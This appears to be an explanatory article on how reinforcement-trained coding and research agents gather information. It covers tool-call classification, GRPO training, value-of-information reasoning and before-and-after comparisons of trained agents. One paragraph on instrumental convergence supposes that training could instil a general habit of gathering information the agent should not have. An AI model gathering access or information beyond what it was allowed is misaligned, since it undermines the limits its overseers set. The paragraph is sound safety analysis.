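# How reinforcement-trained coding and research agents gather information

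## Agents, tools and training: the background

Coding agents and research agents are language models that work on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results until they have a patch or an answer. Many of these calls gather information without changing anything. The agent opens files, searches, runs commands to see their output, and sometimes asks the user a question. Developers train many of these agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the score on each attempt shapes its later behaviour. This training can make an agent gather more or less information before it acts, and the right amount varies by task.

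### The agent loop

Take a small bug. A calendar program rejects 29 February, and a test in the project already fails for that reason. A coding agent might proceed as follows:

1. It searches the project for the function `parse_date`.
2. It opens two files, the one that defines the function and the one that holds the test.
3. It runs the failing test and reads the error message.
4. It edits one line.
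5. It runs the test again, and the test passes.
6. It writes the user a short message describing the fix.

Each request to search, open, run or edit is a tool call. The model produces text that names a tool and its inputs. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The harness also supplies the prompts and the limits. Claude Code, the coding product described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, is a harness. The same model can behave differently in a different harness, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together.

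A turn is one pass through the loop, in which the model writes, calls one or more tools and receives their output. The example has six turns and six tool calls, since the second turn contains two calls and the last contains none. Anthropic counts turns this way in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A similar test-fixing job there takes only four turns, because the agent skips the initial search and edits the code and reruns the tests in a single turn. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, instead uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. By that definition the whole calendar repair is a single turn, so turn counts from different publications may not be comparable.

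The full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the final result, is a trajectory. Other names for it are "transcript" and "trace". Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an alternating sequence of observations and actions,

$$o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots$$

where $o_0$ is the task description, each $a$ is a command and each later $o$ is the output of the command before it. Behind the observations lies the true state of the environment: every file, every running process. The agent never sees that state directly. It knows only what its commands have returned, which is why it has to gather information at all.

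The information an agent gathers must fit in the model's context window, which is the most text the model can use in one call, counting both input and output. The window is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Instructions, earlier messages, file contents and command output all accumulate there, and one large file can take up thousands of tokens. When the window is nearly full, many harnesses replace older material with a summary. The agent may then have to reopen a file it has already read, which looks redundant to anyone who doesn't know about the summary.

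Research agents run the same loop with other tools. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, contrast them with retrieval-augmented generation, an older method in which a system typically fetches documents once and then writes its answer. A search agent decides when and where to search and what query to use, and can revise the query after seeing the results. Research tasks also have a less definite end than programming tasks, which makes it harder to tell when an agent has read enough. Tests show whether a patch works, but a market survey and a scientific review require different degrees of completeness, and experts can disagree about whether either is complete.

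### Five kinds of information-gathering action

An information-gathering action is one an agent takes to learn something rather than to change the work. Five kinds cover most of what coding and research agents do. The tool names below come from Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code; other harnesses have close equivalents.

| Kind | What the agent does | Tool in Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
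| File read | Opens a file whose location it knows | `Read` |
| Code search | Looks for a name or pattern across the project | `Grep`, `Glob` |
| Diagnostic command | Runs a program, test or system command to see the output | `Bash` |
| Web or document retrieval | Queries a search engine or fetches a page | `WebSearch`, `WebFetch` |
| Question to the user | Asks for a requirement or a preference | `AskUserQuestion` |

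A tool's name does not reliably show what an agent used it for. `Bash` runs any shell command, including commands that print files, search them or run tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind the code editor Cursor, mentions that during training the model sometimes stopped using every tool except the terminal. Counting only calls to a file-reading tool would then suggest that the agent had stopped reading, even if it read as much as before.

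The number of actions an agent needs to find something also depends on its tools. Composer 2 can search code by meaning as well as by exact text. In *SKYRL-AGENT*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave their coding agent a search tool that uses the code's grammatical structure. An agent with either kind of tool may find in one call what another finds in five, and the difference in counts then reflects the harness more than the model.

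The scheme's categories overlap at verification, because a test can both check one edit and guide the next. In the calendar example, the agent ran the same test twice. It learned what was wrong from the first run and checked its repair with the second, but if the second run had failed, the new error message would have guided the next edit. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that these phases "blend together". *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) avoids the problem by separating exploration from commitment, the act of handing in a final answer, and counts unit tests and trial runs of the code as exploration. That division suits a study of when agents stop. A study of whether agents look before they edit also has to record whether each test run came before or after the first edit, because the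 command is the same in both roles.

### Training on the result alone

Reinforcement learning for agents usually begins with a model that can already call tools. The trainers have it attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust its parameters so that what it wrote in the better-scoring attempts becomes more probable. With an outcome-only reward, the score depends only on the final result. In the usual version for code, as Golubev and colleagues define it, an attempt earns 1 if the final patch passes the validation tests and 0 if it does not, and every step before the end earns 0. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with public parameters, using 7,249 tasks built from real software projects. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported bugs in Python projects, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 11% to 39%. About nine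 points of that gain came from a preliminary round in which the model learned to imitate its own successful attempts.

An outcome-only reward has no term for reading or searching. If attempts that start by running the failing test succeed more often, training strengthens that habit even though no one specified it. Cao and colleagues explain that most methods also mask out tool output, so that the model is trained only on the text it produced. It learns to issue the command that opened a file but does not learn to reproduce the file.

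Real training runs often reward more than success alone. Golubev and colleagues penalize attempts that exceed a set number of steps. Cursor's reward for Composer 2 includes a length penalty based on tool calls, turns and other factors, as well as separate terms for coding style and communication. A change in how much such an agent reads therefore cannot be attributed solely to the reward for success.

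The commonest way to turn scores into parameter changes is group-relative training, which goes by the name GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well an attempt should go and compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO dispenses with the second model. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. The advantage of attempt $i$, the number that fixes how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

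$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Some variants omit the division by $\sigma$.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the calendar bug pass. The mean reward is 0.25, so a pass is 0.75 above it and a failure is 0.25 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the two passing attempts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the other six. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless file read in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug.

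When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how often this happens. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group have the same result with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, this is true of about two-thirds of groups of eight. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, the paper puts the share at 44%. An agent trained with a pass-or-fail reward therefore learns about gathering information only from tasks that it solves some of the time.

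Researchers disagree about whether to divide by $\sigma$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that dividing by the small standard deviation of a group that splits seven to one inflates the advantages on nearly settled tasks. In a group with seven successes and one failure, the division changes the failure's advantage from −0.875 to −2.65. This objection is right about individual attempts but easy to overstate. Bay and Yearick prove that for pass-or-fail rewards, the strength of a task's whole update is proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it. An evenly split group therefore produces the strongest update under both rules, other things equal. The division raises the strength of a seven-to-one group's update from 44% of that maximum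 to 66%.

Cursor's reason for omitting the division is more directly relevant to information gathering. When every attempt in a group is equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation gives small differences in behaviour enormous weight. For example, if eight attempts all pass but a tiny penalty for each search leaves four with a score of 0.99 and four with 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are plus and minus 1. The advantages would be the same if four attempts had passed and four had failed, so a penalty meant to break ties counts as much as success in that group.

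Dr. GRPO also removes the original formula's averaging over the length of each attempt, which makes the penalty per token smaller for longer failures. In an experiment on mathematics problems with a small model, removing both the averaging and the division kept responses from growing wildly and considerably shortened the wrong ones. The experiment used written answers, not tool-using trajectories. But every additional read lengthens a trajectory, so a smaller penalty per token for long failures could affect how much an agent reads even when the reward doesn't depend on reading.

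### The value of information

None of this settles how much an agent should gather. Decision theory has a standard yardstick, the value of information, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. It is the result an agent can expect if it acts after learning something, minus the result it can expect if it acts now, minus the cost of learning:

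$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

Here $q$ is a question, a search or any other inquiry, $y$ ranges over its possible answers, and $p(y)$ is the probability of each. The agent's current beliefs are $b$, and its beliefs after answer $y$ would be $b_y$. $V$ is the expected result of the best action available given a set of beliefs, and $c$ is the cost. Dong and colleagues use the plain name for the first two terms alone and add "net" when the cost is subtracted.

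Suppose an agent assigns a 70% probability to a calendar bug being in the parser and 30% to it being in a table of month lengths. It can fix either but will submit only one patch. If it patches the parser now, it has a 70% chance of success. Running a test would reveal the bug's location with certainty but carry a penalty equal to 0.05 of a solved task. The net value of the test is 1 − 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the agent should run it. If the agent instead assigned a 97% probability to the parser, the net value would be −0.02, and it should patch the parser without testing. More generally, if every possible result of an inquiry would lead to the same action, the inquiry has no value before the penalty is subtracted and a negative value afterward.

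Whether an agent searches too much depends on how well it could answer without searching, so a count of searches alone cannot show excess. Ding and colleagues penalize retrieval by discounting the final reward instead of subtracting from it. Under their rule, a question-answering agent should retrieve a document if its chance of a right answer after retrieval, multiplied by the discount, is at least its chance without retrieval. With a discount of 0.9 and 80% accuracy after retrieval, the break-even point is 72%. A model with a 75% chance of answering correctly from memory should therefore not search, while a weaker model with a chance of 72% or lower should search for the same question.

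Applying the formula to a coding agent takes some care, because Dong and colleagues look only one step ahead, valuing each question as if the agent would act as soon as it had the answer. The search for `parse_date` would have little value by this measure because it returns only a file name, even though that name lets the agent read the file next. A one-step estimate will therefore tend to undervalue the early steps of a sensible investigation.

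AI safety researchers have a further reason to study how agents gather information. Ignoring the time and resources it takes, learning something before acting should not lower the expected result for an agent that uses the information well, whatever its goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) derives a result of this kind for questions to a user, provided the agent compares enough candidate actions. Information is therefore a natural candidate for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Reinforcement learning covers many thousands of tasks, and if gathering information helps on most of them, training might reinforce a general habit that carries over to situations where the task does not call for the information or the agent should not have it.

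## Recording and classifying what an agent looks at

To judge whether an agent gathered too much or too little, a researcher needs a record of what it gathered. Most harnesses save a log of tool calls, but turning that log into counts takes several decisions, and researchers who decide differently can get different answers from the same attempt.

### From commands to classes

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, wrote a rule-based program that classifies the tool calls in 143,209 coding trajectories from 117 models. It has ten classes, while *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) makes do with five. For information gathering, four are usually enough: search, read, run and edit. The procedure has five steps:

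1. Save every tool call with its turn number, full arguments, output and exit status. Keep failed and rejected calls but flag them, because a failed read gave the agent none of the file's text.
2. Split each command into its parts and classify each part. A search returns file names or matching lines (`grep`, `find`, `ls`). A read returns the text of a file (`cat`, `head`). A run executes a program or a test, and an edit changes a file.
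3. For each read, record the file and the range of lines that reached the model. If the harness cuts long output short, this range is smaller than the one the agent requested.
4. Mark the first edit to the project's own code. A scratch script that reproduces a bug also changes the disk, but the agent writes it to learn something, so it belongs with the runs.
5. Check a sample of the labels independently.

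In their own check of the program, Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 calls and kept each label on which at least five agreed. The program matched 82.4% of these labels for the main class of action, but only 68.8% for the kind of edit. They deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands in the sample, so the program may make fewer errors on an ordinary log. But no person checked the reference labels, and the six models may share some mistakes.

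### Harnesses with only a shell

Classification is fairly easy when a harness has separate tools for reading and editing, but much harder when the only tool is a shell. `sed -n '10,40p' months.py` prints lines 10 to 40 of a file, while `sed -i` rewrites a file in place. `cat` displays a file, but with `>` it can create one. A single command can also search the project, then print a file, then run a test.

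Models differ in how they use these commands. Badertdinov and Golubev found that, in a generic shell harness, Claude Opus 4.6 made 7% of its reads with `sed -n` and Opus 5 made 58%. GPT-5.5 made 69% of its edits through short Python programs that rewrote the file, compared with 5% for Opus 4.7. A classifier that overlooked inline Python would miss most of GPT-5.5's edits but few of Opus 4.7's, so GPT-5.5 would appear to read for much longer before its first edit than it did.

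Comparing the project's files before and after each call catches every write, whatever command made it. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* classifies each command by both its verb and its observed effect on the files. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a shell tool that does not track which files a command touched, and its instructions advise the agent to run `git status` or `git diff` to find out.

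Reads leave no such trace, so the researcher has to reconstruct them from the command and its output. Recording every file the operating system opens would overcount, because one test run can open hundreds of files whose text never reaches the model.

### A ten-call log

Suppose an agent in a shell-only harness makes ten calls while fixing the calendar bug.

| Call | Turn | Command | Class | What reached the model |
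| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | `grep -rn "parse_date" src/` | Search | Matches in `parser.py` and `forms.py` |
| 2 | 2 | `cat src/parser.py` | Read | Lines 1–180 |
| 3 | 2 | `sed -n '1,60p' tests/test_parser.py` | Read | Lines 1–60 |
| 4 | 3 | `pytest tests/test_parser.py` | Run | One failure |
| 5 | 4 | `grep -n "MONTH_DAYS" src/*.py; sed -n '10,40p' src/months.py` | Search and read | Matches, then lines 10–40 of `months.py` |
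| 6 | 5 | `sed -n '80,120p' src/parser.py` | Read | Lines 80–120, already seen in call 2 |
| 7 | 6 | Inline Python that replaces line 97 of `src/parser.py` | Edit (the first) | Nothing |
| 8 | 7 | `pytest tests/test_parser.py` | Run | All tests pass |
| 9 | 8 | `sed -n '90,105p' src/parser.py` | Read | The edited lines |
| 10 | 8 | `cat src/forms.py` | Read | Lines 1–75 |

The agent then writes a closing message, which makes a ninth turn. The log gives these counts:

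| Count | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Turns | 9 |
| Tool calls | 10 |
| Operations | 11: two searches, six reads, two runs and one edit |
| Calls before the first edit | 6 |
| Distinct files opened before the first edit | 3 |
| Rereads | 2: one of unchanged text, one after an edit |

*Parthenon Law* (2026), a paper on legal agents, uses a simpler rule that classifies each shell command by its first word and groups `python` with tools and scripts. Under that rule, call 5 counts only as a search, so `months.py` is not counted as opened and the number of files opened before call 7 drops from three to two. Call 7 no longer counts as an edit, so the log has no first edit.

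Call 7 also shows why the last column matters. The Python program has to open `parser.py` to rewrite it, but none of the text reaches the model, so the call does not count as a read. Call 10 is harder to judge. The tests had already passed, so the read may have been unnecessary, or the agent may have been checking whether `forms.py` relied on the old behaviour.

### What the usual counts miss

An agent can take fewer turns while doing just as much. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. During reinforcement learning, average calls per turn rose from about 1 to between 1.4 and 1.9, and trajectories became 33–45% shorter at the same performance. If turns fall by 40% while calls per turn rise from 1 to 1.67, total calls stay the same, so batching calls into fewer turns could account for almost all of the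 shortening.

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the limit on steps per task. Attempts that finished in time scored above their group's average, so training favoured agents that packed more into each turn. The agents batched predictable sequences, such as clicking File, Export and PDF, and took actions with uncertain results one per turn. Most of these actions did not gather information, but a coding agent could similarly read three known files in one turn.

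An agent can also take more turns without gathering more information. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Google's Gemma 4 model on data-analytics tasks in Claude Code. With thinking mode off, the model averaged 109 turns, compared with 18 with it on, and one attempt lasted 786 turns. The main cause was a loop of failed edits. The model attempted 2,757 edits across the tasks, and 95% of them failed.

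Counting tool calls solves the batching problem but not the problem of compound commands. *Parthenon Law* compares only changes within Codex and within Claude Code, because one of Codex's shell commands is a smaller unit of work than one of Claude Code's tool calls. Badertdinov and Golubev found that the average number of calls fell from 24.4 for GPT-5.4 to 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while file reads remained about 30% of actions. The newer model may have read less or put more into each command. Counting operations instead of calls would help distinguish these explanations.

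The number of distinct files opened before the first edit measures more directly whether an agent looks before it acts. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), this number rose from 3.45 to 6.92 over a training run. The count is the same whether the agent reads ten lines of a file or a thousand, and it excludes files opened after the first edit. An agent that makes a small trial edit early and then explores widely will therefore get a low score.

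Some rereads are wasteful. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. The more expensive runs of a task contained more repeated views and edits of the same file, and for some models about half of all file actions were repeats. But an agent has good reason to reopen a file that it has changed, or one whose contents it lost when its context was summarized. It may also be reading the next part of a long file. Counting the lines an agent rereads while they are unchanged and still in its context measures redundancy better than counting repeated file actions.

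Response length, the number of tokens the model writes, is a poor proxy for information gathering because it also counts thinking. Yuan and colleagues found that thinking made up 46–68% of Gemma's output with thinking on, and 29–41% of Qwen's. In the trajectories analysed in *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a command to view a file took fewer than 30 tokens to write on average and returned between about 450 and 1,700, depending on the model. An agent could therefore double its reading with little change in response length, or think for twice as long without opening anything.

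Total input tokens count early reads many times, because the harness resends the accumulated history to the model at every turn. In a 50-turn attempt with no summarizing, a 2,000-token file adds 96,000 input tokens by the end if the agent opens it on turn 2, but only 2,000 if the agent opens it on turn 49. A better measure of how much an agent looked at is the number of tokens returned by searches, reads and diagnostic runs, each counted once.

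### Why failed attempts run longer

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed attempts by three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed attempts were longer in every comparison, by 12.6% to 82.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, the open-source harness SWE-agent averaged 152 steps when it succeeded and 180 when it failed. For OpenHands, another open-source harness, the averages were 54 and 99.

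Each thought, action and result counts as a separate step here, so these figures are far larger than counts of tool calls. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) reports a median of 56 steps for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet on the same benchmark, about a third of Majgaonkar and colleagues' averages for that pairing.

Agents take more steps on harder tasks and also fail more often on them, so a link between long attempts and failure does not show that agents should stop sooner. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks. For all 19 agents, the attempts that failed were longer than the ones that succeeded. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful attempts were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones.

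The agents that succeed on a given task also tend to be the stronger ones, so the reversal does not show that additional steps help. Comparing repeated attempts by one agent at the same task controls for agent strength. Bai and colleagues made this comparison using token use rather than steps. Accuracy rose modestly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the second lowest of the four, then levelled off.

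The timing of the first edit has the same problem. Across the 19 agents, Mehtiyev and Assunção found a correlation of 0.68 between how late an agent made its first edit and the share of tasks it solved. At the extremes, the agent with Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and solved 15%, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps and solved nearly 80%. These models are generations apart, so the correlation cannot separate the benefit of looking first from the models' general ability.

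### TRAJEVAL: comparing the trajectory with the correct patch

None of these counts shows whether the agent looked in the right place. TRAJEVAL, the method that Kim and colleagues introduce, checks this by comparing each trajectory with the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers made. It has three stages:

- Search compares the files the agent viewed with the files the reference patch changes.
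- Read compares the functions that appeared in tool output with the functions the patch changes.
- Edit compares the functions the agent edited with the functions the patch changes.

"Search" therefore means reaching the right files, whether or not the agent ran a search command. Each stage has a recall and a precision. For search, they are

$$R_s = \frac{|F^* \cap F_T|}{|F^*|}, \qquad P_s = \frac{|F^* \cap F_T|}{|F_T|}$$

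where $F^*$ is the set of files in the reference patch and $F_T$ the set the agent viewed. If the reference patch for the calendar bug changes only `parser.py`, the agent in the ten-call log has a search recall of 1, and a precision of 0.25 because it opened four files.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three harnesses. They assigned each failed attempt to the first stage at which recall fell below 0.5. Failed attempts that passed all three stages had edited at least half of the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. The table gives the percentage of failures in each group for three of the models in SWE-agent. The PolyBench benchmark has tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

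| Model and benchmark | Missed the files | Missed the functions | Edited elsewhere | Edited the right functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9.1 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 41.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5, PolyBench | 18.8 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench | 28.0 | 39.8 | 11.1 | 21.1 |

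When the five most capable models on SWE-bench Verified failed a task in SWE-agent or OpenHands, they had reached and edited at least half of the correct functions in 60% to 69% of cases. Raising the threshold to 70% of the functions lowers the share in SWE-agent to between 53% and 59%, which is still the largest group of failures for each model.

Kim and colleagues classified 40% of 914 such failures in SWE-agent, from all seven models, as "coherence collapse", in which the agent reaches the correct code and then overwrites its progress or edits in circles. In five cases the agent wrote the exact reference patch and later undid it.

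Searching longer for the bug would not have helped in most of these failures. Reading more code might have, because an agent can find the right function without understanding the code that depends on it. The reference patch includes only what the developers changed, so TRAJEVAL counts reading an unchanged caller as a loss of precision even when the agent needed to read it. The result also depends on the benchmark. On PolyBench, the same five models in SWE-agent edited the right functions in only 21–33% of their failures, and failure to find the relevant files or functions was much more common.

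Function-level results need particular caution. In Kim and colleagues' data, fewer than 9% of successful attempts had an edit recall below 0.8. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only 21–34% of successful patches changed all of the reference functions, although they found a file-level match in over 90%. Differences between agents probably can't explain the gap between the two studies' function-level results, and the two programs may identify functions differently.

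### How deployed models differ

nilenso's *Trajectory shapes*, an analysis from April 2026, compares two models from 2025 in the same harness. It covers 730 attempts by each at tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its first source edit about 35% of the way through an attempt, and GPT-5 at about 50%. Reading, searching and reproducing the bug took up 49% of Sonnet's steps and 61% of GPT-5's.

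nilenso's counts work out to about 36 gathering steps per attempt for GPT-5 and 38 for Sonnet. GPT-5 appears to gather much more because its attempts were shorter, averaging 59.5 steps against 77.5, so gathering made up a larger share of them. GPT-5 made about 24 reads and 10 successful searches per attempt, while Sonnet made about 19 and 18. The first edit came after roughly 30 steps for GPT-5 and 27 for Sonnet. The models differed more after that point. Sonnet ran about three verification steps for every edit, while about 40% of GPT-5's attempts included no verification at all.

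Such differences are common even between agents that perform equally well. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point. Every pair differed reliably on at least two of six measures of workflow, which included the number of actions and the share of them spent exploring. When the researchers split a single agent's attempts in half and compared the halves, they found reliable differences on at least two measures only 6.4% of the time.

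Settings can change a single model's behaviour just as much. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from low to extra-high, the average number of actions rose from 31 to 54. Exploration and reading accounted for about 13 of the 23 extra actions. A comparison of a model before and after training must therefore use the same harness, prompt and effort setting.

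## Comparing coding agents before and after training

Coding agents usually take more turns per task after reinforcement learning. In the run with the most detailed records, the trained agent also opened twice as many files before its first edit. But two other training efforts made attempts shorter or cheaper while raising scores. Some of the agents that took more turns spent them mainly on running commands and editing. Most of these results come from single runs that differ in model, tasks, harness and limits, so the direction of each change is much clearer than its cause.

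### More files before the first edit

*LEGO-RL*, from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has the most detailed behaviour counts. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with public parameters, separately in the OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode harnesses. Each run made three passes through 2,699 software tasks in 126 training steps. In each step, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks and was then updated. The reward depended only on the outcome, with no penalty for length.

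For the OpenHands run, a program scanned 420 trajectories from each end of training:

| Behaviour | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct files opened before the first edit (average) | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Attempts that reread a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Attempts that ran the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Attempts that reproduced the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Malformed calls, as a share of all tool calls | 1.07% | 0.15% |

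Average turns per attempt rose from 46.6 to 83.1. The two sets of trajectories probably covered different tasks, because 420 attempts at eight per task cover only slightly more than 50 tasks. But the number of turns with a tool call also rose, from 69.9 to 106.7, on the validation tasks, which come from SWE-bench Verified and stayed the same.

The longer attempts explain some of the differences in the table. An attempt counts as rereading an edited file or running the test suite if it does so at least once, and an agent that takes 78% more turns has more chances to do either. Attempt length has less effect on the count of files before the first edit, since turns after that edit can't raise it.

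Reading made up about 34% of the OpenHands agent's calls both before and after training. Shell commands that inspect files fell from 20.1% to 9.7% of calls, while the harness's own file viewer rose from 14.5% to 24.6%. The agent therefore read more in total because it made more calls overall, and a larger share of that reading came before its first edit.

Even at the end of training, the agent still changed the code before reproducing the bug in almost nine out of ten attempts.

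Some of the extra work seems to have helped. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0% between the first and last of 26 evaluations, while the share that solved the task rose from 63.8% to 68.6%. These changes are consistent with wider reading helping the agent find the bug, but the run has no comparison in which the agent improved without reading more. The share of attempts in which the agent repeated itself until its budget ran out also rose, from 1.6% to 5.4%, or from about 8 tasks in 500 to 27.

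The Claude Code run used the same starting model, tasks and token budget as the OpenHands run, but the agent changed much less. Average response length grew from 41,000 to 51,000 tokens, compared with 43,500 to 90,900 in OpenHands. Turns with a tool call rose from 63.6 to 76.9 on the validation tasks. The share of calls that went to Claude Code's file tools, which appear to include editing as well as reading, fell from 37.8% to 32.0%. If each turn held about one call, the agent made roughly 24 file-tool calls per attempt both before and after training. Most of the added turns must then have gone to other things, including running the test suite.

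Responses grew longer partly because the agents wrote more reasoning. On a fixed set of 120 validation tasks, text outside tool calls rose from 22% to 39% of the response in OpenHands and from 18% to 39% in Claude Code.

### Longer attempts in two other runs

The next two runs used R2E-Gym, a collection of about 4,500 bug-fixing tasks with hidden tests. Both produced longer attempts, but they provide less evidence about how the agents used the extra length.

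In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, for 60 steps. The agent had a single shell tool, at most 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate rose from about 0.11 to a peak near 0.6, then ended at about 0.43. Its average response grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues attribute this growth to the agent learning to take more investigative turns before editing. That may be right, but response length alone isn't enough to confirm it, and they don't report the number of reads or turns.

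The first and last points on the training curve also come from different bugs, because 60 steps with a batch size of 16 cover at most 960 of the 4,574 tasks. Small batches make each point noisy too, which may be why the success rate peaked near 0.6 and finished far below it.

Cao and colleagues counted searches before and after training Qwen3-32B for 125 steps on R2E-Gym, with limits of 50 turns and 32,000 tokens. Searches per attempt rose from 3 to 4 and turns from 18 to 25, so searches remained about one turn in six.

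Even that increase is partly due to the harness. Before training, the model tended to page through files instead of searching them, so the researchers built a search tool whose results ended with hints about which terms to look for next. An agent that follows such hints will search more whether or not the reward favours searching. But the hints don't explain the agent's higher scores, because its solve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 39.4% in a harness with only a shell and a file editor.

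### More running and editing

Attempts can also get longer because the agent does more work after its first edit. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate successful trajectories from two stronger models. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, which they halved when an attempt ran out of turns, tokens or time. On SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 150 turns, the fine-tuned model solved 57.8% of tasks in an average of 93.6 turns. After reinforcement learning, it solved 61.4% in an average of 111.2 turns.

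Most of the increase came from two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that replaces text in a file. Song and colleagues interpret this as more active debugging, in which the agent tests a change, revises it and tests again. Some of the added shell commands may have been reads or searches, but the added edits were clearly not a way of gathering information before acting.

The same model's results at other stages of training suggest that success doesn't require long attempts. As the fine-tuning data grew to 60,000 examples, the average number of turns fell from about 115 to 94, while the solve rate rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. The drop in turns is probably due in part to the examples themselves, since the researchers had discarded demonstrations of more than 100 turns. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 111.

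Finally, Song and colleagues gave the agent a navigation tool, like those in code editors, that can jump to a function's definition or list every place that uses it. They fine-tuned the reinforcement-trained model on demonstrations of the tool. Turns fell to 91.7 and the solve rate barely changed, at 61.0%, so at least some of the turns that reinforcement learning had added were avoidable. The researchers note that the extra fine-tuning alone may have shortened attempts. When they gave the same tool to two other models without fine-tuning them, turns fell by only 3% and 6%.

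A change in limits can easily be mistaken for a change in behaviour. Golubev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B in two stages of reinforcement learning, and the average number of steps per attempt grew markedly in the second. At the start of that stage, they doubled the maximum number of turns, raised the context limit from 65,000 tokens to 131,000 and removed the tasks that the agent already solved most often. Any of these changes could lengthen attempts. The solve rate rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, but the earlier model was tested with the shorter context limit.

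### Shorter attempts with higher scores

The clearest case of decline is a training run by Surge AI, a company that sells training data. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. They made about one pass through 1,700 tasks from Surge's own collections, using 108 rounds of sampling. 1,000 tasks required a change to a real software project, and the other 700 required some other result in a command-line environment. The agent worked in a loop with a shell as its only tool.

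The reward gave partial credit. An attempt that satisfied 3 of 12 requested checks scored 0.25, but any attempt that broke an existing test in the project scored 0. The reward did not depend on the number of steps.

The researchers then compared the original and trained models on outside benchmarks and counted steps on two of them. DeepSWE tasks involve adding new features to existing projects, and the reference solutions add 668 lines on average. Terminal-Bench 3 has hard command-line tasks from seven fields, including science and security.

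| Benchmark | Median steps before | Median steps after | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | 150 | 98 | 30 of 113 | 49 of 113 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 102 | 78 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 |

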